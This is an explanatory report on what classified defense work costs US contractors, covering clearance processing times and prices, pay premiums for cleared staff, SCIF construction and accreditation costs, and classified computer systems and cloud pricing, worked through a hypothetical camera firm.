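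Small firms that keep no classified material on site are the least likely to get a review. A national center oversees about 5,000 such facilities, but its workload in fiscal 2025 was only 100 remote reviews. DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon was also considering changing the required intervals between reviews and giving the military departments more of the work, but as of January 2026 it had not coordinated either change across the department.

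## The cost of cleared staff

A company with a facility clearance still needs employees who are cleared to read classified material. The government pays to investigate them, but the company pays their salaries while they wait for a decision and competes with other contractors for people who already have clearances. For each new hire, the company's costs can be many times the price of the investigation.

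### Who can hold a clearance

Only US citizens can hold personnel clearances, so a company staffing classified work recruits citizens almost entirely. The one exception is the limited access authorization, which is for rare cases in which a contract urgently needs a non-citizen's unusual skill and no suitable citizen is readily available. If Larkfield's German engineer received one for the camera's classified mode, she could not use it on another classified program.

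### From application to decision

Suppose Larkfield hires an optics engineer, a citizen who has never held a clearance, to work on the classified mode. She fills in the SF 86, a long questionnaire about her past, and gives her fingerprints. Once the FSO submits her application, she counts as a cleared employee under the Code of Federal Regulations, whose definition includes people with pending applications. Larkfield must then report adverse information about her, even though she cannot yet open a classified file.

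Errors on the form delay applications. About 3.4 percent of applications failed at this stage in early 2026, and each failure added an average of 12.5 days, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog.

DCSA then checks criminal, credit and other records. For a Secret clearance, an investigator interviews the applicant only if something in the file warrants it. A Top Secret investigation always includes interviews with the applicant and with people who know her. In the last stage, adjudication, officials use the findings to decide whether she is eligible.

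She may be able to start sooner, because DCSA can grant an interim clearance once the early checks come back clean. About 80 percent of workers the government vets can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees reform of government vetting, had data from only about half of agencies the quarter before. The 80 percent figure also includes people whose jobs involve no classified information, so it doesn't show how often contractor employees get interim clearances.

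ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with clearances, published DCSA's latest averages for contractor employees in September 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation (application) | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half the wait now comes after the investigation ends. Investigations have become much faster since 2024. By the council's measure, which leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, the time for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearances, fell from 157 days to 60. The improvement may not last, because DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June.

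DCSA's figures for contractors also used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave March totals on that basis of 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret. If processing speed had stayed the same between the two reports, the slowest tenth of Secret cases would have averaged about 566 days. Speeds probably changed, so this estimate is rough, but a company hiring one or two engineers cannot count on the average wait.

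The underlying data are also poor. GAO found that agencies did not measure part of the initiation stage. *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that GAO's December 2025 review judged 86 percent of the agencies' timeliness data inaccurate and a third of it off by more than 20 percent. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* points out that the council changed one quarter's government-wide Secret figure from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision.

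### Continuous vetting

Under the old system, the optics engineer might not have heard from investigators again until her next reinvestigation, five years later. Now DCSA enrolls her in continuous vetting, which automatically checks records for as long as she holds the clearance and alerts officials to anything that may matter, such as an arrest. The Code of Federal Regulations still describes continuous checks as a supplement to scheduled reinvestigations, but the council reports that they have largely replaced them.

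About 984,000 contractor employees are in the program. Among everyone DCSA vets, cases in which an alert needs further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. An employee with an open alert can often stay in her current job, but the alert can stop her from moving to another contract. LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September that this had happened to some employees, ExecutiveGov reported. She asked DCSA to provide expected processing times and to involve FSOs earlier, since they usually know how to reach the employee. Industry has no reliable estimate of how long an alert takes to resolve, so companies cannot plan for the delay.

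### What the government pays

DCSA sorts investigations into five tiers. DCSA (2025) published these prices for the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, subject to final Pentagon approval:

| Tier | Usual purpose | Investigation only | With adjudication, for the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk jobs | $197 | $338 |
| 2 | Moderate-risk jobs without classified access | $455 | $735 |
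| 3 | Confidential and Secret clearances | $455 | $735 |
| 4 | High-risk jobs without classified access | $4,460 | $4,810 |
| 5 | Top Secret clearances and SCI | $5,890 | $6,240 |

Under the NISP, the government pays these prices, not the contractor. DCSA bills federal agencies, which must have a funding agreement in place before they order an investigation.

If the optics engineer had lived abroad and something in her file required an interview, DCSA would add $990 for overseas checks, $1,056 for the interview and $74 for a screening of her foreign ties, raising the cost of her Secret investigation from $735 to $2,855. Continuous vetting adds $94.80 a year, or $474 over five years. One Top Secret reinvestigation with adjudication costs $3,580, so the new system is also cheaper for the government.

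Prices have risen by about a third since fiscal 2024, but most of that increase reversed an earlier cut. A Tier 5 investigation without adjudication cost $5,596 in 2018 and $4,435 in 2024, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. The current price is only 5 percent higher than in 2018, without adjusting for inflation.

### What a wait costs the employer

If an engineer costs her company $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, and for six months is half as productive as she should be because she cannot do the classified part of her job, the company loses $62,500, half of what it spends on her in that time. That is ten times the current price of a Top Secret investigation with adjudication and 85 times the price of a Secret one.

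The $250,000 figure is realistic. Contractor employees reported average total compensation of $129,264 in ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026). The Defense Department doubled pay to cover benefits and overhead when it estimated the cost of travel reports, and doubling this average gives about $258,500.

The 50 percent loss is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

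| Share of her work lost | Six months | 197 days (average for Secret) | 243 days (average for Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $12,500 | $13,500 | $16,600 |
| 50 percent | $62,500 | $67,500 | $83,200 |
| 100 percent | $125,000 | $134,900 | $166,400 |

Even a 5 percent loss over six months would cost $6,250, about as much as the Top Secret investigation. Larkfield could keep its new engineer busy on the camera's unclassified parts and might lose little more than 5 percent. A firm that does all its work in a secure room would have almost nothing for her to do. If she received an interim clearance after one month and could then work normally, a 50 percent loss would fall to about $10,400.

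The company can avoid paying an idle engineer by delaying her start date until the clearance arrives. But the position stays empty while she waits, and she may take another job.

### The pay premium for people already cleared

Hiring someone who already has a clearance avoids most of the wait. When a vetted worker moves to a new organization within the Defense Department, DCSA takes about two days to approve the transfer, according to the Performance Accountability Council. An employer should therefore be willing to pay a cleared worker more than an equally skilled one without a clearance. The available evidence does not show how much more employers actually pay.

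The pay figures in ClearanceJobs' compensation report rise steeply with the level of clearance:

| Type of vetting | Average total compensation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Public trust (no classified access) | $103,192 |
| Defense Department Secret | $107,439 |
| Defense Department Top Secret | $126,839 |
| Defense Department Top Secret with SCI | $139,261 |
| Intelligence agency clearance | $165,063 |

People with Secret clearances earned only 4 percent more than people in public trust jobs, who go through government vetting but do not see classified information. People with Top Secret clearances earned $19,400, or 18 percent, more than those with Secret clearances.

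Much of that step could come from where people work. Respondents in Virginia, Maryland and Washington, DC, averaged about $20,000 more than respondents elsewhere in the country, and the agencies that handle the most sensitive material are concentrated there. Experience and occupation matter at least as much. People with ten or more years of experience averaged about $29,000 more than people in mid-career. Senior engineers averaged $150,651, while senior staff in security, law enforcement and related jobs averaged $115,551. ClearanceJobs did not adjust for these differences, so its averages cannot show how much a clearance would add to a particular engineer's pay.

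ClearanceJobs also compared the pay of people who still work in cleared jobs with that of people who have left them. Those who had left averaged $98,054, which the company presents as evidence of the clearance's value. But people leave cleared work for many reasons, including layoffs and moves to cheaper regions, and some of these would lower their pay with or without a clearance. Among respondents who got a raise, 38 percent credited their own performance and only 3 percent credited a higher clearance.

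The data on veterans are better, but they also do not separate the effect of a clearance from the effect of job skills. Researchers at RAND matched more than a million military service records with Social Security tax records to follow veterans' earnings for three years after they left the service. Veterans of intelligence and information technology jobs were more likely to find well-paid civilian work than veterans of combat, medical and transportation jobs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Skills with security clearances, like intelligence and information technology (IT), lead to high-paying jobs* (2021) suggests that demand for Top Secret clearances may have helped, but those veterans also had skills that civilian employers wanted.

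The available evidence doesn't support a precise figure for the pay premium that cleared staff receive. IBM's *Working in the security clearance world*, for example, puts the premium at 5 to 15 percent for Confidential and Secret clearances and 15 to 25 percent for Top Secret, but describes these figures as general trends. No published study appears to have compared the pay of cleared and uncleared people in the same job, location and career stage.

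The cost of waiting gives a rough idea of what a clearance is worth to an employer. If hiring a cleared engineer saves $62,500 and she stays four years, the company could spend up to $15,625 a year more on her, or about 6 percent, before it would do better to hire someone without a clearance. If she stays only two years, the limit is $31,250 a year, or 12.5 percent. A company would pay more if waiting meant losing a contract, and much less if it could give new hires unclassified work.

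The premium for cleared staff can also add costs beyond the pay of new hires. A company that raises its offers to attract cleared candidates may have to raise the pay of its current cleared employees to keep them from leaving for the same money elsewhere.

### Turnover

When a cleared engineer leaves, the company must again either pay a premium for a replacement who is already cleared or wait for a new hire to get a clearance. Turnover therefore costs more in classified work than in similar unclassified work, even if people leave at the same rate.

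In ClearanceJobs' survey, 78 percent of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year, and 49 percent had been with their employer for two years or less. Those figures probably overstate how often cleared staff leave, because many people who consider moving never do, and a job board's survey may draw more responses from people who are looking for work. The survey has no comparison group of uncleared workers, so it does not show whether clearances make people more likely to move.

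The longer-term losses may be harder to replace. About 46 percent of respondents were at least somewhat likely to leave cleared work within five years, with retirement the most common reason. The industry keeps a cleared worker who moves between contractors, but when one retires, some company eventually has to put a new person through the clearance process.

### Time away from the job and work that must stay on site

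Cleared employees spend some of their paid time on briefings, refresher training and personal reports. An engineer who costs $250,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $125 an hour, so a foreign-travel report that takes half an hour costs about $63. If all the engineer's security duties took eight hours a year, which is a guess, they would cost $1,000. A full week would cost $5,000, still far less than a long wait for a clearance.

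The limit on working from home is a bigger constraint. An engineer can use classified material only in places and on computers that the government has approved, so she can't work on it at home. Larkfield's optics engineer could revise the housing drawings at home on a suitably protected laptop, but she would have to work on the classified mode on site. A specialist in another city would have to move, travel regularly or work from an approved site nearby, so the company has fewer candidates to choose from and may have to pay for relocation.

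A third of the cleared workers surveyed by ClearanceJobs said remote work options would make them happier. The share whose employers allowed remote or hybrid work fell from 57 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025. ClearanceJobs links the drop to federal return-to-office orders, which also covered unclassified work, so the drop does not measure how much classification itself keeps people in the office.

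## Building and running accredited secure rooms (SCIFs)

Engineers must do classified work in an approved place, not at home. A secure room for intelligence material costs several times as much to build as ordinary office space, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). Its author, Isaac Fisher, manages facilities security at the defense contractor Honeywell Aerospace.

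Many secure rooms in industry are simpler than SCIFs. Fisher says private companies have more than ten thousand secure areas and that the most common type is the open storage area, which holds classified information outside the special intelligence systems. Larkfield could keep its Secret performance data in one. Since January 2026, companies have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where government and industry discuss the NISP.

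Suppose Larkfield wins a second contract, to tune its camera using intelligence reports on foreign vehicles. If the reports are SCI, Larkfield needs a SCIF. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705) has set the policy for these rooms since May 2010. Builders take the details from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

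### Walls, doors and alarms

The type of wall depends largely on whether employees must lock the material in government-approved safes when they aren't using it (closed storage) or can leave it on desks and shelves (open storage).

For closed storage, the specifications suggest a wall with three layers of five-eighths-inch wallboard, one on the outside and two on the inside. Builders pack the cavity with sound-absorbing material, stagger the joints of the two inner layers and seal the top and bottom edges. They must finish and paint the wall from the true floor to the true ceiling, including any part that ceiling tiles will hide. Most of this work keeps conversations from being heard outside, so a closed-storage room where nobody discusses classified information has no sound requirement.

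Open storage may also need protection against break-ins through the walls. Builders can weld or screw steel mesh to the studs every six inches, or glue and screw half-inch plywood to them. A company can avoid this expense if the room already has what the specifications call security in depth, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate or a ring of alarmed offices. An existing brick or concrete wall may also be strong enough. The same SCIF can therefore cost less on a guarded campus than in a shared office building.

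Floors and ceilings must meet the same standards as walls and have as few openings as possible. Ducts, pipes and cable conduits count as part of the room's perimeter, because sound can travel along a duct and a person may fit through a large one. A company converting an existing office may have to change the ventilation, wiring and sprinklers as well as the walls.

Each SCIF has one primary door, with an approved deadbolt, a combination lock that meets a federal specification, and an access control device such as a badge reader. Other doors need government approval. The room also needs an intrusion detection system and someone who will respond to its alarms. A small room needs most of the same equipment as a large one.

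### Electronic emanations

Computers and cables give off faint signals that an eavesdropper with the right equipment may be able to pick up and read. The government's program to prevent this is called TEMPEST. A government-certified specialist reviews the plans for each room and recommends countermeasures.

The specifications do not require radio shielding in every SCIF. The specialist orders it when the room contains electronic equipment whose signals would still be too strong at the edge of the surrounding area that security staff can inspect. A room deep inside a company's site may need no shielding, while an identical room beside a public corridor may need foil in every wall.

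Shielding and testing requirements vary by agency. In July 2023 the Navy required approved shielding in all new SCIFs that support its missions, and in existing ones when they are renovated, according to Adamo Security, which sells SCIF construction and benefits from such orders. The CIA's representative said in NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025) that the agency accredits rooms without TEMPEST testing if companies build them to CIA standards.

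Testing can also cause delays. At the same meeting, industry asked to use its own certified specialists because the government had too few (NISPPAC, 2025). In March 2026, an industry member warned that a draft government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was rating nearly every situation as high risk. If agencies adopt the tool as drafted, companies may have to pay for shielding in rooms that would not have needed it before.

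### From concept to accreditation

A SCIF project begins when a government sponsor needs the company to handle SCI. The sponsor's accrediting official oversees the project and makes the final decision. A site security manager runs security during construction, full time or alongside another job, depending on the project's size.

The company describes the proposed room in a pre-construction checklist, and the official considers the threats, the neighbors and any existing protection. The site security manager then writes a construction security plan, which covers who may enter the site and how the company will protect the drawings. The official must approve the plan before the company awards a construction contract, and must approve the final design before building starts. A company that orders materials before then may have to replace them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center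 warns that prefabricated rooms may not meet SCIF standards even when their manufacturers claim they do.

In the United States, American companies using US citizens should do the construction. Permanent residents and protected refugees may also work on the project, but the official must then make sure the plan includes extra precautions. Control measures can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The security manager inspects the work throughout and has three business days to report any departure from the plan.

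The fixed facility checklist records how the builders' choices meet the standard, including the method used to fasten the steel mesh. The official can accept an alternative to a standard feature if it protects at least as well, although an untested substitute cannot replace some items, such as the combination lock. An agency that wants more than the standard also needs a waiver, which limits extra demands that other agencies might not recognize. If the official is satisfied, the room receives its accreditation and goes into a central register of SCIFs.

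Industry members told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Cushman & Wakefield is a property broker with an interest in clients starting projects early, and the industry members were lobbying for faster approvals. The two estimates are consistent only if much of the accreditation work happens during planning and construction.

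The wait can cost about as much as a small room. Larkfield would lose $500,000 on a team of eight engineers if each lost half her work for six months, at the earlier figure of $62,500 per engineer. The engineers must also be briefed into SCI before they can use the finished room. A Defense Department official told the committee that an Air Force pilot program had cut the processing time for these approvals by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

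### The Army Corps of Engineers' costing method

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives a simple method for early budgets. The method starts with the cost per square foot of an ordinary military office building, adjusted for location, size and expected construction date. The planner then chooses two factors for each of five project features, one for construction and one for security labor, which includes people who watch the builders.

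Extra cost per square foot = baseline × (sum of construction factors + sum of security labor factors)

The Corps worked through an example for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the continental United States, with a baseline of $252.40:

| Feature | Construction factor | Security labor factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sound protection but no TEMPEST shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
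| Continental US location | 0 | 0 |
| US labor pool | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Extra cost per square foot | $201.92 | $227.16 |

The security features add about $429 per square foot of SCIF to the cost of the building, and more than half of that is labor. In the example, the SCIF is part of a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters that would otherwise cost $7.0 million. It takes up 17 percent of the floor space but adds $3.2 million, or 46 percent, to the price.

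Shielding would raise the extra cost from $429 to $631 per square foot, or by about $1.5 million for the whole room. The specialist's decision on TEMPEST therefore affects the budget far more than the choice of lock does.

The bulletin expired in October 2014 and its prices are out of date, but a planner can apply its factors to a current baseline. Suppose Larkfield wants a 900-square-foot SCIF and ordinary office construction costs $300 per square foot. The factors for a room under 5,000 square feet without shielding add up to 2.0, so the security features would cost $600 per square foot, or $540,000. With shielding, they would cost $756,000.

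These estimates may be too high for a contractor in the United States. The security labor factor of 0.50 covers the cost of watching the builders, and the Corps took its threat categories from the specifications' chapters on construction abroad. For domestic projects, the accrediting official decides whether the builders must be watched. If Larkfield's project doesn't need this, the cost without shielding falls to $405,000.

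The next table converts the Corps's factors into multiples of ordinary office cost. The multiples include the office space itself and assume the lowest threat category.

| Size of SCIF | Without shielding | With shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 square feet | 3.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 2.7 times | 3.5 times |
| Over 50,000 square feet | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |

Fisher's "several times" is consistent with these multiples. At the Corps's 2012 baseline, they come to between $631 and $959 per square foot.

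### Industry prices and the cost of small rooms

SCIFs average from $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. Area Development is a trade magazine about choosing business sites, so its audience includes people who sell building projects. Its range overlaps with the Corps's figures, but this is weak confirmation because the Corps's prices are from 2012 and include a new building, while a contractor often fits out an existing office. Without the building, the Corps's figures run from $379 to $707.

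Size alone could explain much of the industry range. Some costs are the same for any room, including the primary door, the alarm controls and much of the paperwork. Wall costs depend on the length of the perimeter, and flooring, lighting and ventilation costs depend on the area. If F is the fixed cost, w the cost per foot of wall, P the perimeter, v the cost per square foot of floor and A the area, then:

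Total cost = F + wP + vA

Cost per square foot = F/A + wP/A + v

As a square room grows, its area increases faster than its perimeter, so fixed costs per square foot (F/A) and wall length per square foot (P/A) both fall. The table uses invented prices of $120,000 for fixed costs, $500 per foot of wall and $300 per square foot of floor.

| Square room | Perimeter | Total cost | Cost per square foot |
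|---|---|---|---|
| 400 square feet | 80 feet | $280,000 | $700 |
| 900 square feet | 120 feet | $450,000 | $500 |
| 2,500 square feet | 200 feet | $970,000 | $388 |
| 10,000 square feet | 400 feet | $3,320,000 | $332 |

The smallest room costs more than twice as much per square foot as the largest, although all four have the same walls and equipment. A company that used the largest room's rate to budget for a 400-square-foot room would set aside about $133,000 but pay $280,000.

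The Corps's method also makes small rooms more expensive, but only in broad steps, so a closet and a 4,900-square-foot office suite get the same factor. In the Corps's example, the extra cost would be about $2.52 million for a room just under 5,000 square feet and about $2.15 million for one just over. The $380,000 difference comes from the change in factor, and planners near the boundary should not treat it as a real saving.

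### Special access programs and shared use

A special access program needs a similar room, called a special access program facility (SAPF). Companies often want to use one room for both kinds of work, and the specifications allow it. If a company has built a SAPF to the SCIF specifications and has complete construction records, the accrediting official will also accredit it as a SCIF. If records are missing or the program granted waivers, the official may refuse, and the company may have to build a second room.

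When one room serves both purposes, it must meet the stricter requirement on each point. A company that takes on another intelligence program can often set aside a compartmented area inside its existing SCIF. The specifications prohibit a separate alarm for that area.

Industry says that agencies do not always accept each other's accreditations. Kathy Andrews, who spoke for contractors on physical security at the May 2025 meeting, asked NISPPAC for a way to settle such disputes so that companies could share "very costly facilities." Spangler and Adler argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that agencies have fallen short of ICD 705's risk-management goals and should stop focusing on individual vulnerabilities. Contractors can rent accredited space from other companies, which matters most to new firms.

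### Costs after the room opens

Someone must respond when a SCIF's alarm goes off. The accrediting official can allow up to 15 minutes if the site has security in depth, but a stricter accreditation may require a response within five. A company on a guarded base or campus may be able to share the existing guard force. Elsewhere, the required response time can limit where a company puts its SCIF.

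Few small firms can afford their own round-the-clock guard, so most small facilities with classified storage must rely on other arrangements. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $350,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. That is more than two and a half times what the average small-business facility in the 2017 survey spent on all its security.

The company also has to maintain the alarms and locks, control the combinations, supervise visitors and prepare for government inspections. Replacing approved equipment can be slow. At the March 2026 meeting, one attendee said her company had spent over a year trying to buy a new security container as the government phased out an older type. The contracting officer had authorized the purchase, but the company still lacked a government account code.

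The room also slows daily work. People cannot bring in their phones and may have to leave to take a call or look something up. If each of Larkfield's eight engineers lost ten minutes a day over 240 working days, the company would lose 320 hours a year, or $40,000 at $125 an hour. INSA, an association for the intelligence and national security community, has recommended financial incentives for people who work in SCIFs, along with better technology and more areas for personal communication. Employers would pay any such incentives on top of the premium they already pay for cleared staff.

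The annual cost of the room also depends on how long the company can use it. Spread over ten years, Larkfield's $540,000 comes to $54,000 a year, or $6,750 for each of the eight engineers. If the intelligence contract ends after three years and nobody else needs the room, the cost rises to $180,000 a year, or $22,500 per engineer.

### The revision of ICD 705 and older rooms

Accounts of a "new ICD 705" often mix up a past government project to bring older SCIFs up to the existing standard with a current one to write a new standard.

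In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs and SAPFs in the United States to comply with ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to Fisher. Contractors had to submit plans for fixing their older rooms, in many cases by the end of 2025. Andrews told NISPPAC that agencies were not responding to the plans companies had already submitted. Without those responses, companies had trouble getting executives to approve the spending. She also said the military services had set different dates for SAPFs.

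The government withdrew the planning requirement on May 4, 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield. The broker says individual programs and sponsors now set their own dates in place of a single government-wide one. Fisher's article still gives the 2028 deadline, perhaps because he wrote it before the May memo. A company with an older SCIF needs to ask its sponsor when the room must comply.

At the May 2025 meeting, officials were still planning to upgrade the 705 series and revise all 14 chapters of the specifications. Some descriptions overstate how far the new standard has progressed. In October 2025, the law firm Holland & Knight told clients that the government had already updated ICD 705 and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild to add radio shielding. The 2020 specifications already required a TEMPEST review and included shielding where a specialist called for it, though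 *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) described TEMPEST as a new part of the rules.

The industry spokesman on physical security expected one of the revised standards in early 2026. After the May memo, Cushman & Wakefield still described the revision as forthcoming and said that version 1.5.1 of the specifications remained in force. It added that existing accreditations would not exempt rooms from the new requirements. Version 1.5.1, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), changed a chapter on spaces for allied personnel and otherwise kept the 2020 building rules.

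The cost of upgrading every older room is unknown. *Senate Report 119-51* describes a bill that would require the Director of National Intelligence to estimate the federal cost of making all the intelligence community's SCIFs comply with ICD 705. That estimate might not include contractors' own spending.

Renovating a SCIF involves costs beyond materials. Stolley and her colleagues say that companies will need temporary space because they cannot use a SCIF during the work. That may be too strong, since the specifications allow renovation next to classified work if barriers keep the builders away from it. A company in a leased building may also need the landlord's consent, and the renovation may not be worthwhile if the lease is about to end.

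A company planning a new SCIF has to decide whether to install shielding that its sponsor does not yet require. By the Corps's factors, installing shielding during construction would add $216,000 to the cost of Larkfield's room. If adding it later would cost $400,000, an assumed figure that includes temporary space, Larkfield would save money on average by installing it now if the chance of a later requirement is above 54 percent. This calculation ignores the advantage of paying later. Waiting becomes more attractive if the intelligence contract might end before the new rules arrive.

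## Classified computer systems and cloud regions

Besides an approved room, a contractor needs an authorized computer system for its classified work. DCSA supervises about 6,000 contractor systems, according to its *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, while GAO gave 5,500 in April 2026. Until recently, contractors had to build these systems themselves. They can now rent Secret computing from a cloud provider, though providers do not publish the price.

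### Seven steps to authorization

The Code of Federal Regulations divides the process into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Larkfield would follow them for the standalone computer it uses to analyze test results for the camera's classified mode.

To prepare, Larkfield appoints an employee as the system's security manager and works out who will use the computer and for what. It then categorizes the system by the harm that a leak, an unauthorized change or an outage would cause. Unless the contract specifies other levels, the baseline is moderate for confidentiality, low for integrity and low for availability. The low availability rating saves money because Larkfield can usually stop work during a breakdown instead of paying for a standby system.

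The category determines the starting list of security controls, which are safeguards such as activity logs, password rules and disabled USB ports. Larkfield adjusts the list to its circumstances, puts the controls in place and describes each one in a system security plan. It then tests the controls and certifies to DCSA that they work. A DCSA specialist reviews the package, and the agency decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to authorize the system.

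Monitoring continues as long as the system is in use. The security manager makes sure the company's yearly self-inspection covers the system, briefs new users and reports changes that affect security. Some changes require a new authorization, so an engineer who wants different analysis software may have to wait for a decision.

Companies submit all this through eMASS, a government website. DCSA warns that users who haven't logged in for more than 90 days must submit their account paperwork again. A small firm with one computer that rarely changes could easily go that long without logging in.

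If Larkfield's standalone computer were connected to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, it would need a government sponsor and would face additional inspections by DCSA teams that US Cyber Command has certified.

### Where the costs arise

The 2017 survey gave no separate figure for contractors' computers, so the size of each item below is a matter of estimate.

The most visible expense is duplication. Larkfield's engineers need one computer for office work and another for classified work, each with its own software licenses, backups and printer. But labor probably costs more than equipment at a small company. Suppose the classified computer and its software cost $15,000 and last three years, which is $5,000 a year. If the security manager costs $250,000 a year full-time and spends one day a week on the system, her time costs $50,000 a year, ten times as much. A second computer under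 the same plan might add $5,000 a year and take up very little more of her time.

She also needs a clearance, as does anyone else with administrator access to classified data. Larkfield cannot use the outside IT firm that runs its office network unless that firm has cleared staff and a facility clearance.

Isolation slows routine maintenance. An office computer downloads its updates automatically, but on an isolated system an administrator has to obtain each update elsewhere, scan it, carry it across on approved media, install it and record the work. Known flaws therefore stay unpatched longer. Isolation makes those flaws harder to exploit from outside, but it gives less protection against an employee who already has access.

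Moving files in the other direction takes more care, because a file that looks unclassified can contain classified information. A trained employee has to check each file before it leaves the system. If Larkfield's engineers make ten transfers a week and each takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 167 hours over 50 working weeks, or $20,800 at $125 an hour. Large programs can automate some transfers with government-approved filtering equipment, but they have to buy it, configure it and get it authorized.

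Encryption becomes a major cost once a system covers more than one site. A company normally has to use equipment or methods approved by the National Security Agency to protect any classified link that leaves its secure area. It also needs trained people to keep track of the devices and their keys. Larkfield avoids these costs because its system is a single computer in one room.

### From commercial cloud to Top Secret regions

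Cloud providers spread some of these costs across many customers. A cloud region is a group of data centers that customers use as one location. The Defense Department assigns impact levels to the cloud services it buys, and higher levels allow more sensitive information. The table uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the example because AWS publishes the most about its regions.

| Type of region | Most sensitive information allowed | Impact level | AWS example |
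|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Public or low-sensitivity information | 2 | Ordinary regions |
| Government | CUI and some unclassified national security systems | 4 and 5 | GovCloud, opened 2011 |
| Secret | Secret | 6 | Secret regions, first opened 2017 |
| Top Secret | Top Secret, including SCI and special access programs | None | Top Secret regions, first opened 2014 |

The opening dates come from AWS. Security changes most between the government and Secret regions. GovCloud is a separate part of AWS that customers reach over ordinary networks, whereas the Secret region is air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet. According to AWS, the Secret region must also meet the intelligence community's rules for computer systems. AWS (2025) announced that a second Secret region opened in the western United States in October 2025, giving customers a backup location.

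For years, classified cloud regions served government work, and contractors that wanted to run their own classified systems had to build them. On June 30, 2026, AWS opened its Secret regions to cleared contractors through Secret Cloud for Industry, MeriTalk reported. Northrop Grumman is the first user. AWS claims the service cuts the time needed to set up a classified system from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026), but no independent measurement of the time saved is available yet.

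Contractors that rent computing capacity must still work within DCSA's compliance framework, and they need cleared users, an approved room for the terminals and a protected connection. For Larkfield, which has one computer, the connection alone might cost more than the machine that renting would replace. A company that needs hundreds of processors for a few weeks at a time has much more to gain from renting.

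### Published prices

The clearest comparison is for machines with accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation for AI models. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists what customers pay to reserve them. These were the hourly prices in early August 2026, for machines with eight Nvidia accelerators each:

| Accelerators | Commercial US regions | GovCloud | GovCloud premium | Secret and Top Secret |
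|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | $98.84 | $102.96 | 4.2% | Not published |
| 8 × B300 | $112.32 | $117.00 | 4.2% | Not published |
| 8 × H100 | $41.53 | Not listed | Unknown | Not published |

A company that rents a B200 machine for 100 hours would pay $10,296 in GovCloud, which is $412, or about 4 percent, more than in a commercial region. That difference is small compared with ordinary variation in market prices. The price of the H100 machine in Ohio rose by 32 percent between March 2025 and August 2026. In August 2026, the H100 machine cost 10 percent more in the United States than in London. AWS planned to revise its prices again in October.

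Other published figures are higher but measure different things. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* puts prices in that region 17.8 percent above those in the cheapest region for a common set of machines. The cheapest region may be in another country, so part of the gap may be unrelated to security. GovCloud (US-East) also offers only 39 percent of AWS's machine types, and a customer whose preferred type is missing may have to pay for a larger one.

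Salesforce, which sells business software, charges an extra 15 percent of a customer's net spending for its government cloud and 25 percent for the version at impact level 5. Its price list has no price for the Top Secret version, so customers must contact the company.

### What contracts show about classified prices

The Defense Department buys cloud services at every classification level through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a set of contracts with AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle that has a $9 billion ceiling. The AWS contract, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), has separate lines for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services. AWS can add a service to the catalog without negotiation only if the price is "at or below commercial catalog pricing." If the price is higher, AWS must send the contracting officer data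 to support it.

This rule puts some pressure on classified prices, but it doesn't show they match commercial ones. The contract's price attachment is called "JWCC Catalog, Discounts, Premiums, and Fees," so the parties at least allowed for premiums. Alee Long, who manages the program, named "commercial parity" among its benefits in remarks published by AFCEA, but didn't say whether she meant prices, features or both. Microsoft has a JWCC price calculator, but only people with a government access card can open it.

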